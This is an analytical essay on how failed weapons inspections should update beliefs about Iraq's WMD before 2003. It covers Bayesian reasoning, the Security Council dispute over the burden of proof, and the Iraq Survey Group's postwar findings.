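But searches of a country whose government may be hiding something are not independent. If Iraq moved its weapons whenever inspectors approached, it could defeat every visit in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that any weapons are hidden so well that no inspection will ever find them. Otherwise, each inspection has a 50 per cent chance of success. The probability that all ten inspections fail is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or just over one half. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons would end about 82 per cent sure, the same as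 after a single search with an even chance of success. Another hundred inspections of the same kind would change almost nothing. To learn more, inspectors have to use a method that can work even when the weapons are well hidden, such as tracing suppliers or interviewing a driver abroad.

If q is 1, the formula returns p, and no number of searches can change the belief. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only in this case. If a search has any chance of finding the weapons, finding nothing is evidence, though perhaps weak evidence, that they are not there.

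The value of q also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. The American estimate of October 2002 put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it made in the previous year. Production on that scale would have needed plants, raw materials, storage and many workers, and inspectors who visited 411 sites had a reasonable chance of noticing some of them. They were much less likely to find a few hundred old shells, and had almost no chance of finding a vial of bacteria in someone's refrigerator. UNMOVIC's results should therefore have counted heavily against a large revived programme and only slightly against small remnants.

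Nobody could measure q for Iraq, because past finds were not a reliable guide to how often inspectors missed hidden weapons. In the UN Security Council's *4768th meeting* (2003), Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared almost all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed, and that UNSCOM had destroyed them by the end of 1993. For many years after that, inspectors found no significant weapons. Either Iraq had hidden its weapons well, which would mean a high q, or it had destroyed them in 1991 and left little to find, in which case the record could not show how good the inspectors were. The clearest test was the biological factory at Al Hakam. Inspectors visited it in 1991, but UNSCOM did not expose the programme until 1995, mainly by tracing imports. This suggests that a visit alone could easily miss a disguised factory.

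Blix told Arms Control Today that there will always be "a residue of uncertainty" after inspections. He said UNMOVIC had still been relatively far from reducing the doubt to that level because so much was unaccounted for.

### Well hidden

Before the war, the CIA acknowledged in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that nobody had found the mobile factories, and explained that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The Silberman-Robb Commission commented that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the searches were fruitless because there was nothing to find.

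The memorandum was right that failed searches indicate that any weapons are well hidden. In the example of ten failed searches, weapons that still exist are almost certainly in the category that no inspection can find. But the same searches also raise the probability that there are no weapons from 10 to 18 per cent. The analysts missed this because they had taken the weapons' existence for granted.

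A search that finds nothing also cannot make hidden weapons more likely. It could do so only if inspectors were more likely to find nothing when there are weapons than when there are none, which is impossible if they always find nothing when there are none. An analyst who thinks Iraq is perfect at hiding weapons can conclude, at most, that the search changed nothing. Analysts who took the lack of evidence as proof of Iraqi skill, and then became more confident that Iraq had weapons, made an error that no assumption about that skill could justify.

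The commission found the same habit in other parts of the intelligence. Before the war, several people told American agencies that Iraq had no banned weapons, and officers tended to dismiss them as sources of disinformation. Between June 2000 and January 2003, sensors that detect signs such as unusual radiation or chemicals produced over 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons. None gave a definite sign of weapons activity, and they had little influence on the assessments. How much they should have mattered depends on whether the sensors could have detected a real programme, and the commission thought that many analysts did not understand the sensors well enough to know.

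Analysts also misjudged how much searching lay behind the evidence they did find. From March 2002, satellite pictures seemed to show increasing truck movements between Iraqi ammunition depots, and this became the main basis for the claim that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not realise how large the increase was. Some of the apparent rise in activity may have come from taking more photographs. The trucks were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

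According to the commission, American agencies produced no analysis in 12 years that examined whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The national intelligence officer responsible for the region said the idea was so far from analysts' understanding of Iraq that it would have been very difficult to publish even as an exercise in contrary thinking. An analyst who never considers that there may be no weapons in effect sets p at 1. The term 1 − p is then zero, and the formula gives 1 whatever the inspectors report.

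Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, studied both the intelligence failure and the official inquiries into it in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). He argued that analysts neglected negative evidence. They seldom asked what they should have been seeing if Iraq had large active programmes, so they did not notice how much of it was missing. He also criticised the inquiries for relying too much on hindsight. He thought the analysts' inferences were more plausible at the time than the alternatives, and that better methods would have made the analysts less certain without leading them to the opposite conclusion.

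### Whether 90 per cent was a reasonable place to start

The Silberman-Robb Commission also thought it was "not unreasonable" to begin by assuming that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden its biological ones for years and had never given a convincing account of what it had destroyed. American agencies had also badly underestimated its biological programme before the Gulf War. In the commission's view, the analysts went wrong by becoming so sure of this assumption that they fitted the evidence to it.

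Blix objected to reasoning from Iraq's record, saying that a court does not assume someone is guilty of a second crime because he committed the first. That is a good rule for a verdict, but an intelligence analyst estimates a probability, and a government's past conduct is relevant to that. Analysts, however, used the record twice. Iraq's past weapons made p high, and its past skill at hiding them made q high. Both inferences were legitimate, but together they left inspectors with very little power to change the estimate.

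The commission noted in the analysts' defence that many other intelligence services, most inspectors and even Saddam's own generals had believed that Iraq still had weapons. The generals were surprised when Saddam told them late in 2002 that it had none. This wide agreement added little evidence, because most foreign observers were reasoning from the same history and the same gaps in Iraq's accounts. The generals had little direct knowledge, since Saddam had told only a few people about the decision to destroy the weapons.

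A starting belief of 90 per cent was also much easier to justify for some claims than for others. It was reasonable to expect that a country that once had tens of thousands of chemical munitions still had a few, and troops did find some after the invasion. It was much less reasonable to be so sure that Iraq had restarted production. Until 2001 American agencies said they had no evidence of large-scale chemical production, and they changed this in the October 2002 estimate mainly because of the satellite pictures of trucks. They went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying that it had them largely because of Curveball. Without the trucks and Curveball, an analyst would have had only a suspicion based mostly on events before 1998.

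The estimate was also five months old when the war began. Someone who was 90 per cent sure in October that Iraq had revived its programmes, and who gave UNMOVIC an even chance of detecting them, should still have been about 82 per cent sure in March if the unsuccessful search was the only new evidence. But inspectors had also found no banned weapons at some sites that intelligence services had named, which was a reason to question the original 90 per cent.

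## The Security Council dispute over how much proof was enough

By March 2003 the members of the Security Council broadly agreed that Iraq had let inspectors in but had not settled the old questions about its weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that Iraq was wasting its final opportunity, while France, Russia, Germany and China wanted inspections to continue. Much of the argument was about how complete Iraq's account had to be and whether gaps in it could justify a war.

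### A full count or a usable arsenal

In April 1999 Celso Amorim, who had just chaired the expert panel on Iraq's disarmament, warned Council members that they might never be 100 per cent certain that Iraq had completed every step Resolution 687 required. In personal remarks published in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1999), he suggested using a more flexible paragraph of the resolution to accept a lower level of assurance.

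*Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that the panel thought most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone and that further investigation might be reaching a "point of impasse". The panel proposed moving the open questions into long-term monitoring, since inspectors could pursue them with the same powers they used to watch for new weapons work. The fewer questions Iraq resolved, the more intrusive the monitoring would have to be. The Council could then accept some doubt about the past without pretending that there was none. But the plan needed inspectors in Iraq, and Amorim left the Council to work out how to get them back in.

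Scott Ritter, an American who had headed UNSCOM's concealment unit, wanted to change the definition of disarmament. In *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, Ritter (2000) distinguished "quantitative disarmament", which meant accounting for every weapon, component and bit of material, from "qualitative disarmament", which meant eliminating any meaningful ability to make or use such weapons. He argued that Iraq had met the qualitative test by 1997 but could not meet the quantitative one because it had destroyed so much without records.

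Ritter's best example was chemical production. Iraq could have scattered the equipment among civilian factories, where every piece had a legitimate use. But to make chemical weapons, it would have had to assemble the pieces in a particular arrangement that inspectors would recognise. A worthwhile production run would also have needed several hundred tons of raw chemicals. Monitors therefore did not have to find every missing vessel. Ritter also dismissed the missing mustard shells, because only a few hundred were missing and an effective artillery attack would take thousands.

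Ritter's argument was weaker for biological weapons. He wrote that making them required a large and sophisticated infrastructure, especially for filling munitions. That may be true for an army, but after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried more about terrorists, who could do harm with much less. Ritter also thought the missing VX was no longer a threat, partly because he accepted Iraq's claim, which inspectors still disputed, that it had never used stabilised VX in weapons.

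Above all, Ritter's test depended on monitoring, which had stopped in December 1998. He conceded that nobody could be sure what had happened since, but he thought 18 months was too short for Iraq to have rebuilt anything meaningful. By late 2002 the gap in monitoring had grown to almost four years. He was right that Iraq had no usable arsenal, but inspectors had to return before anyone could check that.

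### Omissions in the December declaration

Iraq's declaration of 7 December 2002 was its first chance under Resolution 1441 to answer the questions that UNSCOM and the Amorim panel had left open. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) welcomed the declaration's new material on missiles and biotechnology since 1998, but found no new evidence that would settle any of those questions.

On 19 December the US State Department published examples of what it said Iraq had left out. According to Squassoni, they included the growth medium for biological agents, VX production, the destruction of chemical and biological weapons, and efforts to buy uranium from Niger. Iraq had failed to give a convincing account of the growth medium. But by calling the uranium efforts an omission, the State Department assumed they had happened, which it still needed to prove. The IAEA later found that the documents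 recording the uranium deal were forgeries.

Resolution 1441 also left unclear whether omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration would be a further material breach on their own, because it listed omissions "and" a failure to cooperate. Some governments thought omissions were enough. Others thought Iraq also had to be obstructing the inspectors, which was harder to show once it had begun giving them access.

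### Blix refuses to presume either way

On 27 January Blix divided cooperation into process and substance. He said Iraq was doing rather well on process, such as giving inspectors prompt access to sites, but badly on substance, which meant handing over banned items or providing evidence that they were gone. Iraq appeared not to have come to "a genuine acceptance" of disarmament, he said, "not even today".

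Iraqi officials told Blix that they deserved the benefit of the doubt if nobody could show that they had weapons. He answered that "presumptions do not solve the problem" and that UNMOVIC did not presume either that banned weapons existed or that they did not.

Blix also suggested where Iraq might find evidence even if it had destroyed its weapons files. A government that buys chemicals and runs factories produces budget requests, letters of credit, shipping papers and reports of losses, and keeps them in many offices. Iraq had recently handed over one such record, a 193-page ledger of imports from 1983 to 1990. Blix's strongest point was that Iraq could have done much more even without a perfect record of what it had destroyed in 1991.

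Responding to Blix's report, Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed al-Douri, said, "We open all doors to Mr. Blix and his team", according to the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*. The White House said the report clearly showed that Iraq was not complying. Both statements had a basis in what Blix had said, because al-Douri was talking about access and the White House was talking about evidence.

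### Powell tries to fill the gap

The United States did not strictly need to prove that Iraq had hidden weapons, since the burden of proof lay on Iraq. But governments that doubted the need for war were unlikely to support one because Iraq's records were incomplete. On 5 February Colin Powell therefore tried to show the Council that Iraq was actively hiding things.

Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs of what he said were chemical weapons bunkers at Taji. He said Iraq had cleared them before inspectors arrived on 22 December. He also said Iraq had about 18 mobile biological laboratories, and cited four human sources for their existence. He said Iraq had flown a drone 500 kilometres without refuelling, although it had declared that its drones had a range of only 80 kilometres.

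Powell made specific claims that the inspectors could check. On 14 February Blix discussed one case he knew, in which analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as decontamination vehicles. He pointed out that the two satellite images were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. Blix did not claim to have refuted the rest of the speech. He said governments had sources he lacked, but inspectors could rely only on evidence they could examine themselves and present in public.

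Iraq replied, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb, that the production of such weapons "cannot be concealed" and that inspectors had never faced any obstacles. Hardly anyone could have believed this, because Iraq had concealed the anthrax factory at Al Hakam for four years.

The White House did not think that Blix's reservations changed much. In the White House's *Press Briefing Excerpts* (2003), the president's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, summed up the 14 February report as showing that "the world has no confidence that Saddam Hussein has disarmed". This fairly described what Blix had failed to establish, but it was a much weaker claim than the one Powell had made nine days earlier.

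### Destroying the Al Samoud 2

Blix also announced on 14 February that a panel of missile experts had unanimously judged that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed the permitted range. Iraq had argued otherwise, but agreed to destroy the missiles. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix told the Council on 7 March, by which time inspectors had watched Iraq destroy 34 of them.

Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister, took the destruction of the missiles as proof that inspections worked. His German counterpart, Joschka Fischer, noted that Blix had set Iraq a deadline and that Iraq had begun the work on time, and he wanted deadlines for the other open questions. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, called the destruction a calculated concession on one of 29 categories of unresolved issues. He said Iraq had declared 231 missile engines but imported 380. Powell said nobody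 knew how many missiles there were or whether Iraq could make more.

The destruction of the Al Samoud 2 missiles showed that Iraq would give up a valuable weapon under pressure. It was weak evidence about hidden weapons, because Iraq had itself declared the missiles. It also shows a problem with measuring cooperation by what a country surrenders, since Iraq could earn credit for destroying missiles it still had but not, in the same way, for anthrax that its scientists had poured away in 1991.

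### The debate of 7 March

In his report that day, Blix said Iraq had taken many more initiatives since the end of January. He did not call this the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded, and it was not yet clear how many questions Iraq's efforts would settle. He said that even with Iraq's active help, verifying disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", followed by long-term monitoring.

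The governments opposed to war argued that it made no sense to stop inspections just as they were producing results. Villepin proposed that inspectors rank the remaining tasks, report every three weeks and, if they thought it feasible, work to a timetable shorter than the 120 days in Resolution 1284. Igor Ivanov, the Russian foreign minister, wanted the Council to receive a list of clear and achievable tasks within days. These proposals would have given Iraq definite demands and the Council a way to judge Iraq's progress. But neither minister explained what the Council should do if time ran out and Iraq still could not account for its anthrax.

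The inspections also depended on outside military pressure. Villepin said that the American and British forces in the region supported the Council's resolve. Straw replied that it was the other way round, and that more than 200,000 troops had made diplomacy work. An army of that size could not wait near Iraq indefinitely. Powell recalled that Iraq had promised full access under threat of attack in early 1998, and that the inspectors had left by the end of the year. He expected Iraq to go back to its old behaviour if the troops went home.

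Powell was the most forceful in placing the burden of proof on Iraq. He said inspectors should not have to "look under every rock", because Iraq already knew what it had. In his view, the outcome depended on whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, not on how many inspectors there were or how much time they had. He counted 17 examples in UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues of earlier inspectors finding evidence that contradicted Iraq's account. Straw said that Iraq had "the answer book already" and did not need inspectors to write 167 pages of questions.

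Straw's most telling example was Iraq's response to the Council's October 1991 order to outlaw work on the prohibited weapons. Saddam Hussein did not issue a decree until 14 February 2003, and it applied only to private and part-private companies, not to the state, which had run all the weapons programmes. Iraq could have passed a proper law without finding lost records or digging anything up. Such a law would have proved little about hidden weapons, but Iraq's failure to do something so easy made its other excuses harder to believe.

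Powell's reasoning about the mobile laboratories was much weaker. He said that if Iraq truly wanted to disarm, it would present them to the inspectors, and that the inspectors' need to look for them showed Iraq was not cooperating. But if Iraq had no mobile laboratories, it would have had none to present, and inspectors would still have had to look for them.

### Six tests and ten days

At the same meeting Straw announced an amendment to the draft resolution that the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain had proposed. The amendment gave Iraq until 17 March to show that it was cooperating fully. Five days later Britain added six tests to win over undecided members. Saddam would have to admit on television, in Arabic, that he had concealed banned weapons and promise to give them up. Iraq would have to let at least 30 scientists leave the country for interviews, hand over its remaining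 anthrax or prove that it was gone, finish destroying the Al Samoud 2 missiles, account for its drones and surrender its mobile laboratories.

Iraq had complained for years that it never received a finite list, and this one was short. An Iraq with no hidden weapons could have sent scientists abroad and destroyed its missiles, but it could not have surrendered laboratories that did not exist. It could have explained the anthrax only if the scientists who had secretly dumped it came forward within days. Saddam could truthfully have admitted that he once hid weapons, but not that he still had some. A government with a real stockpile could have passed more of the tests by handing it over.

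The Council never voted on the proposals. Villepin had said that France would not allow a resolution authorising the automatic use of force, and the sponsors abandoned their draft on 17 March. The inspectors left Iraq the next day. Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that he presented the draft work programme required by Resolution 1284 on 19 March. The war began the same day, and the Council "naturally took no decision".

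This programme contained the shorter list of "key remaining disarmament tasks" that France, Germany and Russia had been asking for. In late February James Cunningham, the deputy American ambassador to the UN, had told British diplomats that he did not mind UNMOVIC releasing its long document on unresolved issues, "provided it was not accompanied by the list of key remaining tasks". The Iraq Inquiry does not give his reason. It was probably that the long document read as a history of Iraqi deception, whereas a short list of tasks would have strengthened the case for giving Iraq time to complete them.

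### Whether Iraq could have met the burden

Iraq could have cooperated much better by banning state weapons work, supplying fuller lists of names, searching its archives earlier and letting scientists speak in private from the start. Because it did not do these things in December 2002, it lost two months that it badly needed.

It is much less likely that Iraq could have completed the accounts. People had burned some records, and some witnesses were still lying to their own government. New evidence could also create new suspicions. On 12 February Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons in 1991. Blix called the list useful, but later remarked that if Iraq knew in such detail who had taken part, it must surely also have records of how much they had destroyed. Interviewing the people on the list was probably the best remaining way to test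 Iraq's story, and it would have taken some of the months Blix wanted.

Powell's demand for proof of a "strategic decision" was harder still to meet. He said that if Iraq had made one, its cooperation would be "voluntary, even enthusiastic", as South Africa's and Ukraine's had been. But he and Straw attributed every Iraqi concession to the troops on its borders, so anything Iraq did after the troops arrived could count as coerced. South Africa and Ukraine were also imperfect comparisons. Squassoni pointed out that Ukraine had inherited its nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, and that many observers thought South Africa had dismantled its own because a change of regime was inevitable.

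Powell had good reason to consider Iraq's intentions, since a government that plans to rearm may hand over its old weapons to get rid of the inspectors. But he did not say how Iraq, which had no hidden weapons to reveal, could show that its intentions had changed.

### The cost of a wrong answer

A government may reasonably demand more evidence of disarmament when a mistake could be catastrophic. In the simplest version of this argument, war would remove any hidden weapons, and it has the lower expected cost if

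chance of hidden weapons > cost of war ÷ cost of leaving hidden weapons in place

Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm and leaving hidden weapons in place would do 500. War then does less expected harm if the chance of hidden weapons is above 20 per cent. If leaving the weapons in place would do 10,000 units of harm, the chance only has to be above 1 per cent.

Debs and Monteiro, two political scientists at Yale, use a more developed version of this reasoning to explain the invasion. They argue that if a powerful state could always see a rival starting to build a nuclear weapon, it could deter the attempt by threatening to attack, and there would be no war. But if the rival might build the weapon in secret, the powerful state may attack on suspicion alone. War becomes more likely as the powerful state's information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the losses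 from fighting.

Debs and Monteiro argue that the attacks of September 2001 made American leaders more afraid of an Iraqi bomb and less confident that intelligence would warn them in time. In their view, this led to the "one percent doctrine", attributed to Vice President Cheney, of treating an unlikely but very damaging threat as if it were certain. They use the same theory to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not North Korea, which really had a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea's conventional forces could have done far more damage in a war. Debs and Monteiro stress that they are explaining the decision, not endorsing it.

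Their argument is about nuclear weapons, because only these would have shifted the balance of power that much. But the inspectors' evidence of absence was strongest for nuclear weapons. The unexplained anthrax and VX made it more likely that Iraq was hiding something, but not that it had a nuclear bomb. A government that combined the probability of hidden chemical or biological weapons with the danger of nuclear ones would greatly overstate the case for war. Someone who feared that Iraq would give anthrax to terrorists could reply that the biological danger was bad enough to justify war, but would have to defend that estimate separately.

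The estimated cost of war matters just as much. According to Debs and Monteiro, fellow political scientist David Lake objects that Washington did not seek the best information about the war's likely cost and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. They reply that their theory cannot explain where a government's preferences come from. It can show that invading made sense given what American leaders feared, but not that they were right to fear it so much.

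The Council's third option was to continue inspections. In the invented example, someone who puts the chance of hidden weapons at 30 per cent expects to lose 150 units by doing nothing and 100 by going to war. If six more months of inspections meant a loss of 20 units and were certain to find any weapons, the expected loss would fall to 50 (20 for the wait, plus 30 for the 30 per cent chance of losing 100 in a war). But if the inspectors would miss existing weapons half the time, and a search that found nothing led to no war, the expected loss would be 110 (20 for the wait, 15 for the chance of a war and 75 for the chance of missed weapons), slightly more than the loss from going to war at once.

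Much of the dispute between Paris and Washington was therefore about how good the inspectors were. The example also leaves out that Iraq would have found it harder to build or use weapons while inspectors were in the country. Straw doubted that inspectors could contain Iraq for long, because it had imported hundreds of missile engines under sanctions without anyone noticing.

Another reason to question a stricter standard for Iraq is that the rule was being used for a new purpose. In 1991 the Council placed the burden of proof on Iraq to decide when to lift sanctions. By 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom were using the same rule to decide whether to invade. Squassoni noted that when the penalty for noncompliance is war, some people will expect stronger evidence. Keeping sanctions by mistake did serious harm, but the Council could reverse that decision, whereas nobody could undo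 an invasion.

### Whether any finding would have changed the policy

American policy since 1998 had been to support Saddam's removal. In March 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, said that tough inspections would be "a helpful step forward", but that regime change would be best for Iraq and the region. A year later Cheney said that even complete disclosure would not be enough if Saddam stayed in power.

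Some supporters of a hard line in Washington saw successful inspections as a danger. Clawson (2002), in *WMD Inspections in Iraq*, worried that if inspectors returned and found little, governments would lose the will to keep up monitoring that might have to last for decades. He added that even monitoring that controlled Iraq's weapons would leave Saddam in power. Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, argued that a flawed inspection system was worse than none, because it would create a false sense of security and protect Iraq from military action. Both worked at research institutes and were not stating government policy. But anyone who reasoned as they did would have been more concerned if inspectors reported finding nothing.

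American officials could sincerely believe that Iraq had weapons and also want Saddam gone whatever the inspectors reported. In the same conversation in which he objected to the list of key tasks, Cunningham agreed that UNMOVIC inspectors should accompany American forces after any conflict to witness "the uncovering of WMD and missiles". A government that knew there were no weapons would have had little reason to want independent witnesses. The Pentagon resisted the idea, but Cunningham at least seems to have expected the searchers to find something.

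A favourable finding had a better chance of changing minds in London. Straw told the Council that his government wanted to disarm Iraq peacefully if it could, and Britain had drafted tests that at least allowed for Iraq to pass. By late February, according to the Iraq Inquiry, British officials were "less confident" about the sites they were suggesting to UNMOVIC than about some earlier ones. Blix told the British that three months for inspections was "not fully satisfactory", though he accepted that the decision belonged to the Council. John Chilcot, who chaired the inquiry, said in 2016 that the United Kingdom had joined the invasion before the peaceful options for disarmament had run out.

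## How the Iraq Survey Group established the absence

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for well over a year. It concluded that in 2003 Iraq had no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and no active programme to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The American and British governments, which had gone to war believing the opposite, came to accept most of these findings. UNMOVIC had also found no stockpile before the invasion, but it had not convinced either government.

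### A search run by the occupying powers

In *Finding the Truth*, Duelfer recalls that the Pentagon consulted former UNSCOM inspectors in September 2002 about how to hunt for Iraq's weapons. The inspectors recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. Military planners instead created a task force that followed the invading troops from one suspected site to the next, and it found no weapons.

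The Iraq Survey Group took over at the end of May 2003 and was fully operational by August. About 1,600 people, including support staff, worked for it, and they came from the United States, Britain and Australia. Interrogators, translators, intelligence officers and weapons specialists shared a headquarters at Baghdad airport, and the group had its own small military units. A general ran the organisation, while a civilian adviser chosen by the CIA director led the investigation.

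The New York Times reported in October 2003 that the Iraq Survey Group's search had already cost at least $300 million and that the Bush administration was asking Congress for over $600 million more. In 2004, explosions killed four American soldiers who were protecting the group's teams.

UN inspectors had no part in the Iraq Survey Group's work. In April 2003 British officials agreed that a restructured UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be the "most credible way of certifying elimination", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD* (2016). They wanted independent witnesses so that nobody could doubt the discoveries the Coalition expected to make. Blix suggested that UNMOVIC could verify whatever the occupying forces found. But Washington distrusted UNMOVIC, and John Bolton, the State Department official responsible for arms control, expected the issue to fade "as the Coalition made discoveries".

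### David Kay changes his mind

David Kay, an American who had led some of the IAEA's most confrontational inspections in 1991, was the group's first civilian head. In October 2003 he told Congress that his team had discovered "dozens of WMD-related program activities" and equipment that Iraq had concealed from UNMOVIC (*Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*). He had found no weapons, but he warned reporters not to conclude that there were none, because Iraq was a huge country and there was still a lot to do (The Washington Times, 2003).

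By December Kay had decided that there was no stockpile, and he left Iraq. Washington was also moving his staff to the fight against the insurgency, which reportedly contributed to his resignation. On 28 January 2004 he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "It turns out we were all wrong, probably, in my judgment". His reason was that the search had been "sufficiently intense" to make large stockpiles of usable weapons highly unlikely (Washington Times, 2004).

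The search had found no weapons by October and still none by January. Kay changed his mind because he now thought the search would have found a large stockpile if Iraq had had one.

### Sites, papers and people

The Iraq Survey Group began with a list of more than 500 places that American agencies had linked to weapons. By October 2004 it had visited 1,200 suspected sites, according to Senator Carl Levin's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). Looters had reached many of them first. At 11 major ammunition depots, the group examined activity that analysts had taken for the movement of chemical weapons and found plausible ordinary explanations. These explanations removed some of the reasons for believing that the weapons existed.

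Troops had also seized thousands of boxes of documents. Hundreds of linguists, most of them at a warehouse in Qatar, summarised the papers for analysts, who could ask for full translations. A few documents about weapons had looked especially interesting but turned out to be forgeries, and nobody learned who had made them.

The oil ministry's records had survived in good order, so the group could trace how Iraq earned and spent money outside UN controls. Funding for the military industries had risen from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001. Iraq had used smuggling networks to buy missile parts and conventional arms, but the investigators found no evidence that it had used them to buy chemical weapons ingredients in bulk.

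The best information came from people. The group interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, gave senior prisoners written "homework" and compared their answers with each other and with captured documents. For example, when investigators showed Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan a document about his role in allocating oil contracts, he told them more about the corruption. American forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, and a single FBI agent talked with him for several hours a day over several months. Saddam had little reason to be frank, except that he wanted to shape how history would remember him and did not trust his ministers to do it.

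This evidence had weaknesses. Prisoners feared prosecution, and many blamed people who were dead or had fled. Few of the analysts knew Iraq well, and some left just as they were becoming useful. Duelfer complained that others kept returning to the prewar assessments instead of investigating what had actually existed.

Still, the methods had different weaknesses. Iraq could have hidden an arsenal from site inspections by burying it in the desert, but it would also have had to keep the arsenal out of its purchasing records and rely on the silence of everyone who had made, moved or guarded it, even after the government fell.

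### Duelfer's findings

Charles Duelfer replaced Kay in January 2004 and published his main report that October. The table draws on the key findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the accompanying chapters, and on the addendums summarised in *The search for WMD*.

| Programme | Main finding | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended the programme in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it declined | The fate of some equipment with possible nuclear uses |
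| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible signs of later production | The group could not examine all of Iraq's conventional ammunition |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the programme by 1996 | No record proved that all the bulk agent was gone, and up to 25 bombs were untraced |
| Long-range missiles | There was no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after 1991, but it had designed new ones with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres | Whether the new missiles were meant for banned warheads |

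The group also found that Iraq's intelligence service had run secret laboratories to test poisons, some of them on people, and had never declared these laboratories to the UN. It found no sign that the laboratories had produced chemical or biological weapons for the army, but looters or officials had emptied many of the sites before investigators arrived.

Duelfer concluded that Saddam had intended to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that the old weapons were gone. The group found no written plan and no officials assigned to make one. Saddam's ministers said they had understood his wishes from long experience and occasional remarks. Saddam often left such decisions unwritten, so the lack of a plan is only weak evidence that he had no such intention. But without a plan, the finding depends largely on what his subordinates believed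 he would have done.

### The reservations and the Syria claim

Duelfer told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks, although he judged that there were none. In his message introducing the Iraq Survey Group's report, he suggested that "we recognized no evidence" might be more accurate where investigators had written that they found no evidence of something. Investigators can miss evidence because they do not understand what they are looking at.

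The possibility that Iraq had sent its weapons abroad before the war was harder to investigate, because no search of Iraq could rule it out. A working group looked mainly at Syria. According to a summary in the Daily Alert's *Addendum to Report on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, it found evidence that a Syrian security officer had started a discussion about possible cooperation on banned weapons. It also received reports of material leaving Iraq that might have included such weapons, and judged them credible enough to pursue. None of the Iraqis it questioned gave information supporting a transfer.

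On 8 November 2004 a suicide bomber attacked a convoy taking Duelfer to a meeting about the Syrian connection. The United States then stopped all the group's information-gathering missions, so the investigation never finished. In an addendum published in April 2005, the group called its results inconclusive. It thought an official transfer to Syria was unlikely, but could not rule out "unofficial movement of limited WMD-related materials", as quoted by Fox News.

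Newspapers ran opposite headlines about this finding. Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Iraqi WMD Move Themsevles, Maybe to Syria* (2005) compared two of them. The Washington Times reported that the CIA could not rule out a transfer, while the Washington Post reported that there was no evidence Syria had hidden Iraqi arms. Both were defensible, but each left out half of the finding.

The Iraq Survey Group did not finish investigating whether Iraq had moved weapons to Syria in early 2003, but its other findings made a large transfer much less plausible. The evidence indicated that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991 and made no more, so it probably had no arsenal left to send. Someone could still have smuggled out some laboratory equipment or a few old shells.

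In a note to the Iraq Survey Group's addendums, Duelfer wrote that any future surprise would most likely concern biological weapons, because they need only small facilities. He thought it very unlikely that a mobile biological factory remained undiscovered. Investigators had talked to so many of the people involved that one of them would probably have given some concrete sign of it.

### Old shells and the meaning of "no weapons"

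Troops did find old chemical weapons in Iraq. By the time of its main report, the Iraq Survey Group had listed 53 chemical munitions, all of which appeared to date from before the 1991 Gulf War. The most dangerous was probably an artillery shell containing the nerve agent sarin, which insurgents tried to use as a roadside bomb in May 2004.

The number of chemical munitions recovered in Iraq continued to grow. In June 2006 the office of US Senator Rick Santorum released the main points of an assessment by the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center. According to the text in National Review, coalition forces had recovered about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin since 2003, and others probably remained. That September British intelligence reported that 545 sarin rocket warheads had been found in southern Iraq. It thought they had probably come from forward ammunition points,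 where soldiers could have lost, abandoned or carelessly disposed of them. It saw no sign of a plan to keep usable weapons after 1991.

In October 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that the government had kept many of the finds secret. The newspaper identified 17 American service members and seven Iraqi police officers who had been exposed to nerve agent or mustard. Some of the munitions held little more than residue, but others could still burn soldiers who handled them.

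The statement "Iraq had no chemical weapons in 2003" was therefore false. But as far as anyone has been able to establish, Iraq had no stockpile its army could have used and was not making new weapons. Santorum was literally correct when he announced that the United States had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but forgotten shells from the 1980s did not confirm the large and partly new stockpile that American agencies had described before the war.

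The group also found a biological example. An Iraqi official had kept seed stocks, small samples of bacteria from which a laboratory can grow more, until investigators recovered them in 2003. They were not a weapon, but they would have made Iraq's declaration false under a rule that allowed it no biological material.

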